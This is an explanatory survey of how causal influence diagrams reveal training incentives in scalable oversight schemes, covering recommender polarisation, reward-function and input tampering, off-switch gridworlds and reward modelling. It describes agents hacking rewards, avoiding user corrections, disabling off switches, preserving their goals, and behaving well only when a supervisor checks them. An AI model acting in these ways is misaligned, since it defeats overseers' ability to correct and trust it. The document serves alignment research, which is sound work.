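# The incentives that scalable alignment proposals create for the trained agent

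## How a causal diagram shows what an agent has an incentive to do

A scalable alignment proposal is a method for training an AI system to do what people want when they cannot fully check what it does. A reviewer may lack the time to read all the code a system has written, or the training to judge its proof of a theorem. Researchers have proposed several ways to help the evaluator. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate the next system. In debate, two systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Such schemes are called scalable oversight because they are meant to let a weaker overseer (a person, or a person with AI helpers) reliably evaluate a more capable system.

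Training usually works through a reward, a number that scores the system's behaviour. It adjusts the system's policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions, to increase the expected reward. The reward is only a proxy for what the designers want, and a system can score well while doing something else. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, cites an agent in the racing game Coast Runners that raised its score by repeatedly collecting power-ups instead of completing the track. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes it among the failures that come from optimising a proxy.

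Proposals for better oversight change what earns the reward, and therefore which parts of the world the agent can gain by influencing. If a human rating supplies the reward, the rater's beliefs may be worth influencing. If a learned model of human ratings supplies it, that model's training examples may be worth influencing too, if the agent can reach them. In this literature, an incentive is a property of an objective in its environment, and concerns what every policy that maximises the objective would do or respond to. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) notes that such an analysis can predict behaviour, imperfectly, without knowledge of how the agent works inside. It assumes only that the agent is capable enough to do what serves its goal. The analysis does require a causal picture of the environment, which can be drawn as a causal influence diagram.

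### Drawing the diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph with three kinds of node. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which set out the main definitions and theorems, gives the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. The system's designers want it to recommend posts that fit the user's interests, and they do not want it to show users polarising content to make their clicks more predictable.

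In the diagram, the choice of posts is a decision node and the clicks, which the agent maximises, are a utility node. By convention, decision nodes are rectangles and utility nodes are diamonds. The user's original opinion and the influenced opinion the user holds after seeing the posts are both chance nodes, as is anything that is neither a decision nor a utility. Arrows run from causes to effects. The posts and the original opinion both have arrows to the influenced opinion, and the posts and the influenced opinion both have arrows to the clicks. The graph cannot contain loops, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

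Unlike other arrows, an arrow into the decision node is an information link, which marks something the agent knows when it decides. If the recommender can read the user's original opinion, say from old comments, an information link runs from that opinion to the posts. Without the link, the choice of posts cannot depend on the opinion.

In the full mathematical model behind the diagram, each chance node and each utility node has a function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and an independent random factor. The decision node D has no function until a policy π supplies one. Once π is in place, every node has a probability distribution, and the total utility U has an expected value, E[U]. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher E[U].

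The diagram is causal because it specifies what happens under an intervention. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which cuts the arrows into that variable and leaves every other function unchanged. Carey illustrates how this differs from correlation with a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy in 90% of cases when it is on and 10% when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass should conclude that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9. Someone who transplants healthy grass onto the lawn learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 0.5. Turning the sprinkler on does affect the grass. One variable can affect another only if a directed path, a chain of arrows that all point the same way, leads from the first to the second.

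Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where practitioners in the 1970s and 1980s used them to help make better choices. Those diagrams represented the effects of a decision but not the effects of interventions on other variables. Judea Pearl's causal models represented the latter, and Philip Dawid combined the two approaches in 2002. Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford applied the combination to AI safety in a series of papers between 2019 and 2021. One of these, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), drew several safety proposals in the same notation to compare them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that the earlier papers used "observation incentive" for what is now called value of information, "intervention incentive" for value of control, and "control incentive" for instrumental control incentive.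 *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same notation to formalise the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

### Four questions about a variable

*Agent Incentives* defines four concepts for a diagram with a single decision. Each concept corresponds to a question about some variable X and can be tested using only the arrows. In the table below, X(d) is the value X would take if the decision were d. A context is one possible set of values for the agent's observations.

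| Concept | Question | Formal condition | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it could observe X before deciding? | The maximum of E[U] with the link X → D exceeds the maximum without it | With the link X → D in place, X still carries information about the utilities downstream of D, given D and the other observations |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy change its decision if X changes? | Under every optimal π, some intervention X = x changes D for some values of the random factors | A directed path X → … → D in the reduced graph |
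| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could also set X? | The maximum of E[U] over π and over new functions g for X exceeds the maximum over π alone | A directed path X → … → U in the reduced graph |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the agent's influence on X carry through to its utility? | Under every optimal π, in some context, E[U] changes if X takes the value X(d) for some alternative decision d | A directed path D → … → X → … → U |

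Value of information and value of control are old concepts from decision analysis, and Carey explains both with a coin. A player earns one unit for correctly naming the side a fair coin landed on and nothing otherwise. A blind guess earns 0.5 on average. A player who sees the coin first always earns 1, so the value of information is 0.5. A player who cannot see the coin but may place it heads-up also always earns 1, so the value of control is also 0.5.

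The test for value of information uses d-separation, a rule for determining independence from a graph. A set of variables with known values blocks a path between two other variables if the path contains a chain (A → M → B) or a fork (A ← M → B) whose middle node M is in the set. The path is also blocked if it contains a collider (A → M ← B) and neither M nor anything downstream of M is in the set. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the set. An observation cannot help the agent if it is independent of the downstream utilities in this way, given the decision and the agent's other observations. Deleting the information links from all such observations gives the reduced graph that the table refers to, which the literature calls the minimal reduction.

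The reduced graph matters because agents often observe things that an optimal policy can ignore. Carey's example is a university's system for predicting applicants' grades from their gender and high school. By assumption, race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the education and so the grade, and gender influences none of these. Gender therefore carries no information about the grade once the school is known, so the reduced graph omits the link from gender to the prediction, which rules out a response incentive on gender. The graph keeps the link from school to prediction, and so the directed path from race through school to prediction. It therefore permits a response incentive on race, even though the system never observes race. Value of control uses the reduced graph for a similar reason. If X could affect the utility only through an observation that the agent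 has no use for, the agent would gain nothing by setting X.

Both older concepts overstate what shapes an agent's behaviour because they ignore whether the agent has the means to get the information or exert the control. As Carey and colleagues observe, a chess program would gain from being able to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could do this. An autopilot would gain from knowing its altitude even if the altitude sensor were permanently broken. A response incentive also requires that a change in X can affect the decision, and an instrumental control incentive also requires that the decision can affect X.

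For control, this requirement leads to a more complicated definition, with one hypothetical nested inside another. Carey and colleagues illustrate it with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects attendance, and attendance affects test results. If the lecture is not online, the inner hypothetical gives the attendance there would have been if it were. The outer hypothetical keeps the lecture offline but sets attendance to that number. If the test results would then differ from the actual ones, the lecturer's choice affects results through attendance. With X for attendance and U for results, U(X(d)) is the utility when the decision stays as it is but X takes the value it would have had under decision d. An instrumental control incentive on X is present when this substitution changes the expected utility under every optimal policy.

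The path test rules out an incentive when no directed path leads from D through X to U. In that case, either the decision cannot affect X, so X(d) is the same as X, or X cannot affect the utility. Either way, U(X(d)) equals U and there is no incentive. The test is therefore sound, meaning that whenever it rules out an incentive, the incentive is absent from every model with that graph. If such a path does exist, we can build a model that has the incentive. Let D be 0 or 1, let every node along the path copy the one before it, and let U be the last copy. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Substituting X(0), which is 0, lowers the utility to 0, so the incentive is present in this model. The test is therefore also complete, meaning that no test based only on the graph could rule out more. *Agent Incentives* proves soundness and completeness for all four tests.

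Everitt and colleagues apply the four concepts to a minimal reinforcement learning problem. An agent observes the current state and takes an action that helps determine the next state, which determines the reward. The current state has value of information, value of control and a response incentive, but no instrumental control incentive, because the action comes too late to affect it. The agent cannot respond to the next state or the reward, because they come after its action, but it can gain by influencing them. They therefore have value of control and an instrumental control incentive.

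### The recommender in numbers

Some invented numbers illustrate the content-recommendation example. The user starts out moderate, and the system chooses between two posts. The neutral post doesn't change the user's opinion, and moderate and polarised users both click it with probability 0.5. The polarising post makes the user polarised. Polarised users click it with probability 0.9, and moderate users would click it with probability 0.4.

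| Post | Opinion afterwards | Click probability | Click probability if the opinion stayed moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Polarising | polarised | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A system that maximises clicks shows the polarising post, because its click probability is 0.9, against 0.5 for the neutral post. The test for an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinion keeps that decision but gives the opinion the value it would have had under the neutral post, which is moderate. The click probability then falls to 0.4. Since the polarising post is the only optimal choice, this fall meets the condition for the incentive. With the opinion unchanged, the polarising post does worse than the neutral post by 0.1, and changing the opinion adds 0.5 to its click probability.

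The value of control over the user's opinion, by contrast, is zero here. Even if the system could set the opinion directly, it would still get at most 0.9 expected clicks, and the polarising post already moves the opinion to where it yields that many. If the post polarised only 60% of the users who saw it, its expected clicks would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7, and direct control over opinion would be worth the remaining 0.2. Value of control measures what the agent could still gain from more power over a variable, whereas the instrumental control incentive concerns the power it already has and uses.

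*Agent Incentives* proposes a redesign in which the system is rewarded for predicted clicks, and the prediction comes from a model of the user's original opinion. In the new diagram, the posts still have an arrow to the influenced opinion, but no arrow leads from that opinion to the utility, so the system no longer has an incentive to control it. With the numbers above, the polarising post now scores 0.4 and the neutral post 0.5, so the neutral post becomes the optimal choice. The system keeps an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, which is what the designers want, since it gives the system a reason to pick posts that suit the user. The redesign works only if the prediction is about the original user. A model that learned from users whom earlier posts had already polarised would again let the influenced opinion affect the reward.

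The redesign also changes whether the agent benefits from knowing a user's original opinion. Suppose that half the users are polarised from the start. Under the reward for actual clicks, the polarising post earns 0.9 from every user, so an optimal system gains nothing from knowing the original opinion. Under the reward for predicted clicks, a system that cannot observe the original opinion does best by showing everyone the polarising post, which earns an average of 0.65. A system that can observe it shows the neutral post to moderates and the polarising post to polarised users, and earns an average of 0.7. The original opinion now has a value of information of 0.05. If the diagram includes an information link from the original opinion to the system's choice of post, the opinion also has a response incentive.

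Removing the incentive does not guarantee that the user's opinion stays the same. If moderate users click the polarising post with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the redesigned system prefers that post again, by 0.6 to 0.5, and the user ends up polarised. The change of opinion contributes nothing to the reward, since the score would still be 0.6 if the opinion had stayed moderate. The polarisation is a side effect, and the definition of an instrumental control incentive deliberately excludes side effects because the agent has no reason to cause or increase them. Carey uses a separate term, "impact incentive", for the wider notion, which covers variables that every optimal policy shifts away from some baseline, whether or not the shift increases utility. A diagram permits an impact incentive on a chance node whenever both the node and some utility are downstream of the decision, and the influenced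 opinion in the redesigned recommender still meets that condition. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a forum discussion of the redesign, describes the redesigned agent as myopic because it puts less effort into changing the user's opinion than an agent that maximises actual clicks would, but its choices may still end up changing that opinion. An agent with an incentive will search for more effective ways to shift the user's opinion, while an agent without one will shift it only as far as attractive content happens to, though the harm to a particular user could be the same.

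### How far the tests reach

A missing path rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that one is possible. In the example where the reward is actual clicks, if the polarising post changes the mind of only one moderate user in ten, its expected clicks are 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45. The neutral post is then better, with 0.5, and there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though the graph has not changed. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so one worth a thousandth of the reward looks the same as one worth half of it. Carey adds that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits it. He suspects that a proof might follow the lines of a known result about d-separation, which shows that variables are almost always dependent when the graph allows them to be.

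The path test also does not show how the agent would exert its influence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an agent whose human overseer can override it. The agent may avoid the override by behaving well in plain view or by manipulating what the human knows. Both methods work through the human's information, so the test gives the same result for both. This limitation applies to every proposal in which a person evaluates the agent. The evaluation can shape the agent only if there is a path from the agent's output through the evaluator's judgement to the reward. Finding that path is therefore not evidence of manipulation, and one also has to ask which ways of influencing the judgement earn the most reward.

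The results also depend on how the modeller draws the diagram. Carey gives the example, which he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, of a Q-learner, a reinforcement learning system that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the whole learner as an agent that maximises reward, the next state lies on a path from decision to reward, so the diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the modeller treats only the component that picks the highest estimate as the agent, with the estimate as its utility, the effect on the next state becomes a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same physical system. Carey regards this sensitivity as an open problem, so an analyst has to defend the choice of what counts as the agent and what it maximises. Even a well-chosen diagram describes only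 optimal policies for the stated objective, and a trained agent may have learned to pursue a different goal.

All of the theorems so far assume one decision, while most agents make many. One remedy is to treat the choice of policy as the single decision, as Everitt and colleagues do in their work on agents whose users sometimes override their actions. The individual actions become chance nodes that depend on the policy node and on the override scheme. An early action that influences the overseer, who later gives a reward, then lies on a path from decision to utility, so the control test applies unchanged. However, the simple test for a response incentive does not cover what the agent observes along the way, because those observations now feed into its actions and not into the decision node.

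Another remedy is to analyse each decision separately. Carey proves that if every other decision is turned into a chance node and the single-decision test then rules out an incentive, that incentive is absent whatever policy, optimal or suboptimal, governs the other decisions. If the test does not rule it out, the answer can depend on how the agent makes those other decisions. In Carey's example, a lock has the combination 9-9 and the agent sets each digit in a separate decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if it has set the first to 9, but not if it has set the first to 8, because then the lock will not open whatever it does next.

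Modeling other agents with goals of their own requires a larger framework, the causal game, in which each agent has its own decision and utility nodes. Carey points out that if a second agent is drawn as a chance node instead, the single-agent tests may err in both directions. They may allow for an incentive that is impossible, because a rational opponent will never behave in some of the ways that a chance node could. They may also miss a real incentive, because an opponent who can observe the agent's policy and adapt to it creates a route of influence that no arrow in the original graph represents.

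Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, model a form of scalable oversight in which a learning agent and a helper agent both send feedback to a human. They ask how the learner would behave if someone altered the helper so that it always approved. If the learner knows about the alteration before it settles on its policy, it can adapt to the helper's constant approval. If the alteration comes afterwards, the learner goes on acting as though the helper might still criticise it. The model leaves open whether the helper will criticise the learner's faults or collude with it to manipulate the human. This depends partly on whether each agent optimises its own choice separately or reasons as if both were choosing at once.

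## Reinforcement learning with a reward function the agent can change

Most proposals for scalable oversight start from reinforcement learning and change where the reward comes from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts over many time steps and tries to maximise the sum of its rewards. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the world is in a state Sₜ at time step t and the agent takes an action Aₜ. The next state depends only on Sₜ and Aₜ, and a fixed reward function assigns a reward to each state.

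In practice the reward function may not stay fixed. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* notes, some physical system has to compute it, and that system is part of the world the agent acts on. Usually it is a program on a nearby computer, and an agent that could edit the program could collect high rewards without doing its task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward-function tampering. One of their examples is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set the score directly. The Coast Runners agent exploited a badly chosen score but left the scoring program alone, so it did not tamper in this sense.

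Designers can isolate or encrypt the reward function, but Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, do not expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They instead look for a way to change the agent's objective so that it gains nothing from tampering.

### The path through the reward function

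Everitt and colleagues include the reward function in a causal diagram by giving it a parameter Θₜ, a set of numbers that determines which reward function the computer is running at time t. The reward is Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Another parameter, Θ*, stands for the reward function the designers intended.

A process with three steps has states S₁, S₂ and S₃, parameters Θ₁, Θ₂ and Θ₃, rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃, and two actions, A₁ and A₂. Each action has arrows to the next state and the next parameter. The next parameter also depends on the current parameter, the current state and Θ*, because the user may correct the reward function. Each reward has arrows from the state and the parameter at the same time step.

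The first action can therefore affect later rewards in two ways. It can change the state of the world, through the paths A₁ → S₂ → R₂ and A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃, which is how the designers want the agent to earn its reward. It can also change the reward function, through the paths A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ and A₁ → Θ₂ → Θ₃ → R₃. By the path test, the diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on Θ₂ and Θ₃, but the agent has no such incentive if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

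This does not depend on there being three steps. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a more short-sighted way to train agents, proves that an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on every state and every reward that follows its action. If the reward program is part of the state, the learner therefore has a control incentive on the program too.

The diagram describes an agent that learns and acts in the same world where its reward is computed. But many systems finish training before deployment, and may have had no opportunity to tamper with their reward during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such a system could later come to understand that a particular mechanism produced its past rewards, and take control of that mechanism once it had the chance. The paper also cites evidence of weak forms of tampering by language models in engineered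 tests.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one tile at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its intended task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. At each time step it receives the reward

Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

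Each of the two parameters is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the board. When the agent steps on a parameter's tile, that parameter changes sign. Stepping on the user's tile sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Both parameters start with the wrong sign, so the agent has no incentive to do the intended task until the user corrects them.

The designers rely on the agent not to walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as influencing the reward function by breaking a condition the designers rely on, so an agent can tamper by avoiding a correction as well as by changing the parameters itself.

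The board holds one diamond and two rocks. Suppose the goal area has room for all three. Once the agent has finished moving things, it receives a reward of 1 per step if it visited the user and then delivered the diamond, or 2 if it left the parameters as they were and delivered the rocks. It does best by stepping once on the diamond parameter's tile, so that both parameters are +1, and then delivering everything, for an observed reward of 1 + 2 = 3. The intended reward for the same outcome is 1 − 2 = −1. A standard agent will do this if it has enough time steps to make the detour worthwhile.

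### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. His solution was to let the program simulate possible futures and score them all with the reward function it has at the moment of choosing. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. At time k, a standard agent maximises the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later steps t, while the modified agent maximises the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). The modified agent must be able to find out what reward the function would give in a state it has only simulated, which they call query access to the reward function.

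In the diagram for the first action, the arrows into R₂ and R₃ now come from Θ₁ instead of Θ₂ and Θ₃. This removes both paths that led through the reward function to the reward. The agent might still gain if Θ₁ were different, but Θ₁ is already set when the agent chooses A₁.

At the second step, however, the agent will choose A₂ to suit whatever Θ₂ has become. If the agent takes this into account when it chooses A₁, the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ remains. The agent then has a reason to preserve its reward function, so that its later self pursues its present goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would want to protect their goals for this reason.

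An agent can also be built to plan as if it would keep choosing actions according to Θ₁. Its planning model has no link from Θ₂ to A₂, which removes the remaining path, so the agent has no reason to influence Θ₂. Everitt and colleagues call this agent TI-ignoring and the agent that anticipates its change of goal TI-considering. "TI" stands for time-inconsistency, meaning that an agent's later choices contradict its earlier plans.

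The difference shows up when the agents compare three plans for the board. For each plan, the table gives the reward per step that each agent expects once the objects are in place, and the intended reward for what would actually happen.

| Plan | Objects delivered | Standard agent's score | TI-considering agent's score | TI-ignoring agent's score | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user and leave the parameter tiles alone | diamond | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
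| Walk around the user and leave the parameter tiles alone | two rocks | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Walk around the user and flip the diamond parameter | all three | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The TI-considering agent correctly predicts what it will deliver under each plan but scores the result with the initial reward function, which values a rock at 1 and a diamond at −1. It therefore avoids both the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. By the intended reward, this is the worst of the three outcomes, worse even than that of the standard agent, which rewrites its reward function. The TI-considering agent does not try to change its reward function, but walking around the user is still tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition.

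The TI-ignoring agent expects to deliver the two rocks whatever happens to the parameters. All three plans score 2, so it prefers the quickest. It starts with a wall to its right and the user directly below, and every shortest route to the objects crosses the user's tile. It therefore receives the correction on its way and then gathers the diamond. This good result depends partly on the user's position. If the user were in a far corner, the same agent would go straight for the rocks, because it is indifferent to being corrected.

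In an early experiment, Everitt and colleagues used a version of the board in which the agent could change the rules by pushing words around. This time the reward function correctly rewarded diamonds at first, but there were more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to push the word that determined the reward and then collect rocks. The current-reward-function agent learned one value function for rocks and one for diamonds, and maximised whichever the rules currently rewarded. It collected less reward than the standard agent but was much better at gathering diamonds. If it pushed the word by accident, it could switch to rocks, because its objective gave it no incentive to avoid such accidents.

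The main advantage of the TI-considering design is that it protects the reward function against accidental changes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent will not modify its own utility function if it anticipates the effects of doing so and judges the future by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify that function. In simulations from *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent that builds petrol or electric cars resists only some changes to its reward function. It accepts a change to the reward for electric cars if the new value is below 2, because its successor would still build petrol cars. If the new value is exactly 2, the successor might build either, and the agent suppresses the change. The paper also argues that such an agent will act to block physical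 processes that would corrupt its reward function.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The TI-ignoring agent is often simpler to build because it doesn't have to predict its future reward functions, but it can waste effort. For example, it may spend several steps moving rocks into the goal area and then have to take them out after a correction. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning tries to avoid this choice by having the agent treat corrections as evidence about the reward function its designers intended.

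### Which learning algorithms plan around a change

Some common algorithms resemble one of these designs by accident. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what happens when an agent's executed action differs from the one its policy chose, for example because a supervisor intervened.

Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming the agent will take the best available action at the next step. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning learns the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever intervened, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the agent's next action instead. It also ignores interventions if that is the action the policy chose, but it learns to plan around future interventions if that is the action the agent actually carried out. Evolution strategies, which search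 for the policy that earns the most total reward, also learn to plan around interventions.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on two small gridworlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent before it reached its goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves would then be random. Q-learning and the version of Sarsa that uses the chosen action did not disable the switch, but they drank the whisky. Evolution strategies and the version of Sarsa that uses the executed action avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. No algorithm did what its designers would want in both worlds, because the disposition that keeps an agent from damaging itself also leads it to protect itself from its supervisor.

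In a third environment, the reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit both in a simulation and in the real task. If the agent chose the real task, the supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation and aborted the task if the policy exploited the flaw there. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning learned to attempt the exploit in both places, so the supervisor caught it. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here, despite its lower reward, because its behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

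These experiments changed the agents' actions, not their reward functions. Everitt and colleagues take them as a sign that Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring and some versions of Sarsa TI-considering. This inference is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it.

### Three assumptions

Changing which reward function scores the future removes the tampering incentive only if the diagram lacks certain other arrows. Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions to rule out those arrows.

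The diagram assumes that the reward function is private, affecting the world only through the agent's actions, so no arrow leads from any Θₜ to a state. But if people or other machines can read the agent's code and use it to decide whether to cooperate with the agent, the agent may gain by adopting a reward function that makes it look cooperative, along the path A₁ → Θ₂ → S₃ → R₃. This path does not pass through the agent's later choices, so a TI-ignoring agent has the incentive too.

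The reward function must also be uninformative about the world, meaning that once the agent knows the current state and action, the reward parameters should not help it predict the next state. Otherwise, a TI-considering agent may want to alter its reward function as an experiment, because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. Everitt and colleagues do not need this assumption for a TI-ignoring agent, because it plans as if it will never observe the later parameters.

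Finally, when the agent uses Θ₁ to evaluate a future step, the reward must depend only on the state at that step, not on the reward parameters in force by then. Designers could easily break this assumption while trying to make the agent accept correction, for example by giving it a bonus under its present reward function whenever the parameters later change. The reward R₂ then has an arrow from Θ₂ again, and the agent can earn the bonus by stepping on the parameter tiles itself. As a result, the agent has an incentive to tamper under both designs.

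Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real settings will not fully satisfy these assumptions. For instance, a company's reward program is rarely invisible to everyone the agent deals with. They argue that stating the assumptions at least lets designers judge case by case how serious a violation would be.

### A test with a learned reward function

In the theory, the agent can query its reward function, but in much of deep reinforcement learning it sees only the rewards and has to learn a model of the function that produces them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts the idea to this setting.

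Their agent first learns a reward model and a value function from data that contain no reward hacking. Later, when the agent receives a reward that differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies' policies using the agent's current reward model and value function. The agent learns from the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

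One test used a rocks-and-diamonds world in which each step earned a reward of 1 for a diamond in the goal area and -1 for a rock. If the agent pressed a switch, the reward for a rock became 10. The ordinary learner exploited the switch, while the modified agent kept to diamonds and did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The method did similarly well in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs for each.

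It is less clear how much of this success came from comparing the two copies. Opryshko and colleagues also tried an agent that learned a reward model from the clean data, froze it and then accepted all new experience. It matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. In one of the other two, where a supervisor was sometimes absent, it did far worse than the full method. In the one environment where the researchers varied the amount of clean data, an agent that started with none did no better than the ordinary learner.

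The method also shares some of the TI-considering agent's weakness. It rejects experience that would lead to worse behaviour by its current standards, which is useful when those standards are right. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences. In Everitt and colleagues' original world, where the reward function starts out favouring rocks, an agent that filtered its experience this way could well reject the user's correction.

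### Tampering with the inputs

An agent that doesn't change its reward function may still give the function false inputs. A reward function usually cannot access the state of the world directly and relies on observations, such as images from a camera. If the agent changes the relation between the world and those observations in ways the designers did not intend, Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering. They imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

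In the diagram, let Oₜ be the observation at time t and Φₜ describe how the observation depends on the state. The path A₁ → Φ₂ → O₂ → R₂ permits an incentive to control Φ₂. Current-reward-function optimisation does not remove this incentive, because the present reward function will give a high score to a simulated future full of false observations. The 2016 theorem on self-modification has the same gap. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* notes that the theorem does not stop a chess-playing agent from altering the chessboard program so that the program gives a high reward when the agent is not winning.

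Everitt and colleagues built this problem into another version of rocks and diamonds, with only one real diamond on the board. The agent and its reward function receive the same observation, which covers only the four tiles above and to the right of the agent. The reward depends on how many diamonds this observation shows in the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a special tile, like taping a small picture to its camera lens. The fake diamonds move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

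The agent navigates using the same observations that the reward function receives, so faking them would deprive it of information, which somewhat weakens its incentive to do so. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could fake that camera's input without losing any information.

A reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations could in principle solve the problem. On this board, it could reward the agent only for taking one step up, walking to the right and then stopping. But a designer who can specify the right behaviour that precisely could program it directly.

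A more practical remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that plans needs a model that summarises past actions and observations in a belief state and uses it to predict future observations. The reward function takes this belief state as its input. On the board with fake diamonds, the agent can clear its view at any time, so keeping track of where the real diamond is helps the model predict observations. Taping pictures to the lens would then not change the belief that earns the reward.

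The remedy works only if the reward function interprets the belief state correctly. If it wrongly treats some beliefs as evidence that the task is complete, the agent can gain reward by getting itself into those belief states. The meaning of a belief state can also change as the model learns. One model might represent 90% confidence in a hypothesis as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor as (0.1, 0.9), which a fixed reward function would treat as 10% confidence. A TI-considering agent may therefore have an incentive to prevent changes to its predictive model, including improvements. A TI-ignoring agent has no such incentive if the model is private and the reward function stays fixed, but the change of representation can still cause the reward function to assign the wrong reward.

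The belief state also needs to contain the truth about whether the agent has done its task. Training a model to predict observations doesn't reward it for representing this if no future observation would ever reveal it. In one of the worlds that Opryshko and colleagues used, the agent's job was to water tomatoes, but stepping into a bucket made every tile look like a watered tomato. Their method kept the agent from exploiting the bucket only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the true state of the garden.

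## Reward modelling and recursive reward modelling

Unlike games, tasks such as writing a novel or running a company have no built-in score, and nobody can write down a function that measures how well they are done. Reward modelling learns such a function from people's judgements. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a general approach to alignment, together with a recursive version for tasks that people cannot judge without help.

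In the basic method, the agent acts and a user gives feedback on the results, for example by choosing the better of two attempts. A reward model learns from this feedback to predict how the user would evaluate other behaviour. The agent trains by reinforcement learning, with these predictions as its rewards. Meanwhile, the user keeps giving feedback on the agent's latest behaviour, and the reward model keeps learning from it. The user has to judge only a small part of what the agent does, because the reward model scores the rest. Developers of language models use a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they usually collect the feedback and train the reward model before training the language model.

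Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but they argue that it holds if the user also asks for an explanation.

### The path through the feedback data

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* adds two kinds of node to the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning. Dₜ is the feedback data from time t, and Θᴴ stands for the user's preferences, which the agent cannot observe. The feedback and the reward are then

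Dₜ = G(S₁, A₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ; Θᴴ)

Rₜ = M(Sₜ | D₁, …, Dₜ₋₁).

G is the process that turns behaviour into feedback, and M is the reward model, which learns from all the feedback so far. The first action can raise the next reward by improving the state of the world (A₁ → S₂ → R₂) or by changing what the model learns (A₁ → D₁ → R₂). The feedback data therefore lie on a directed path from a decision to a reward, so the diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on them. This holds even if the agent does not see the data.

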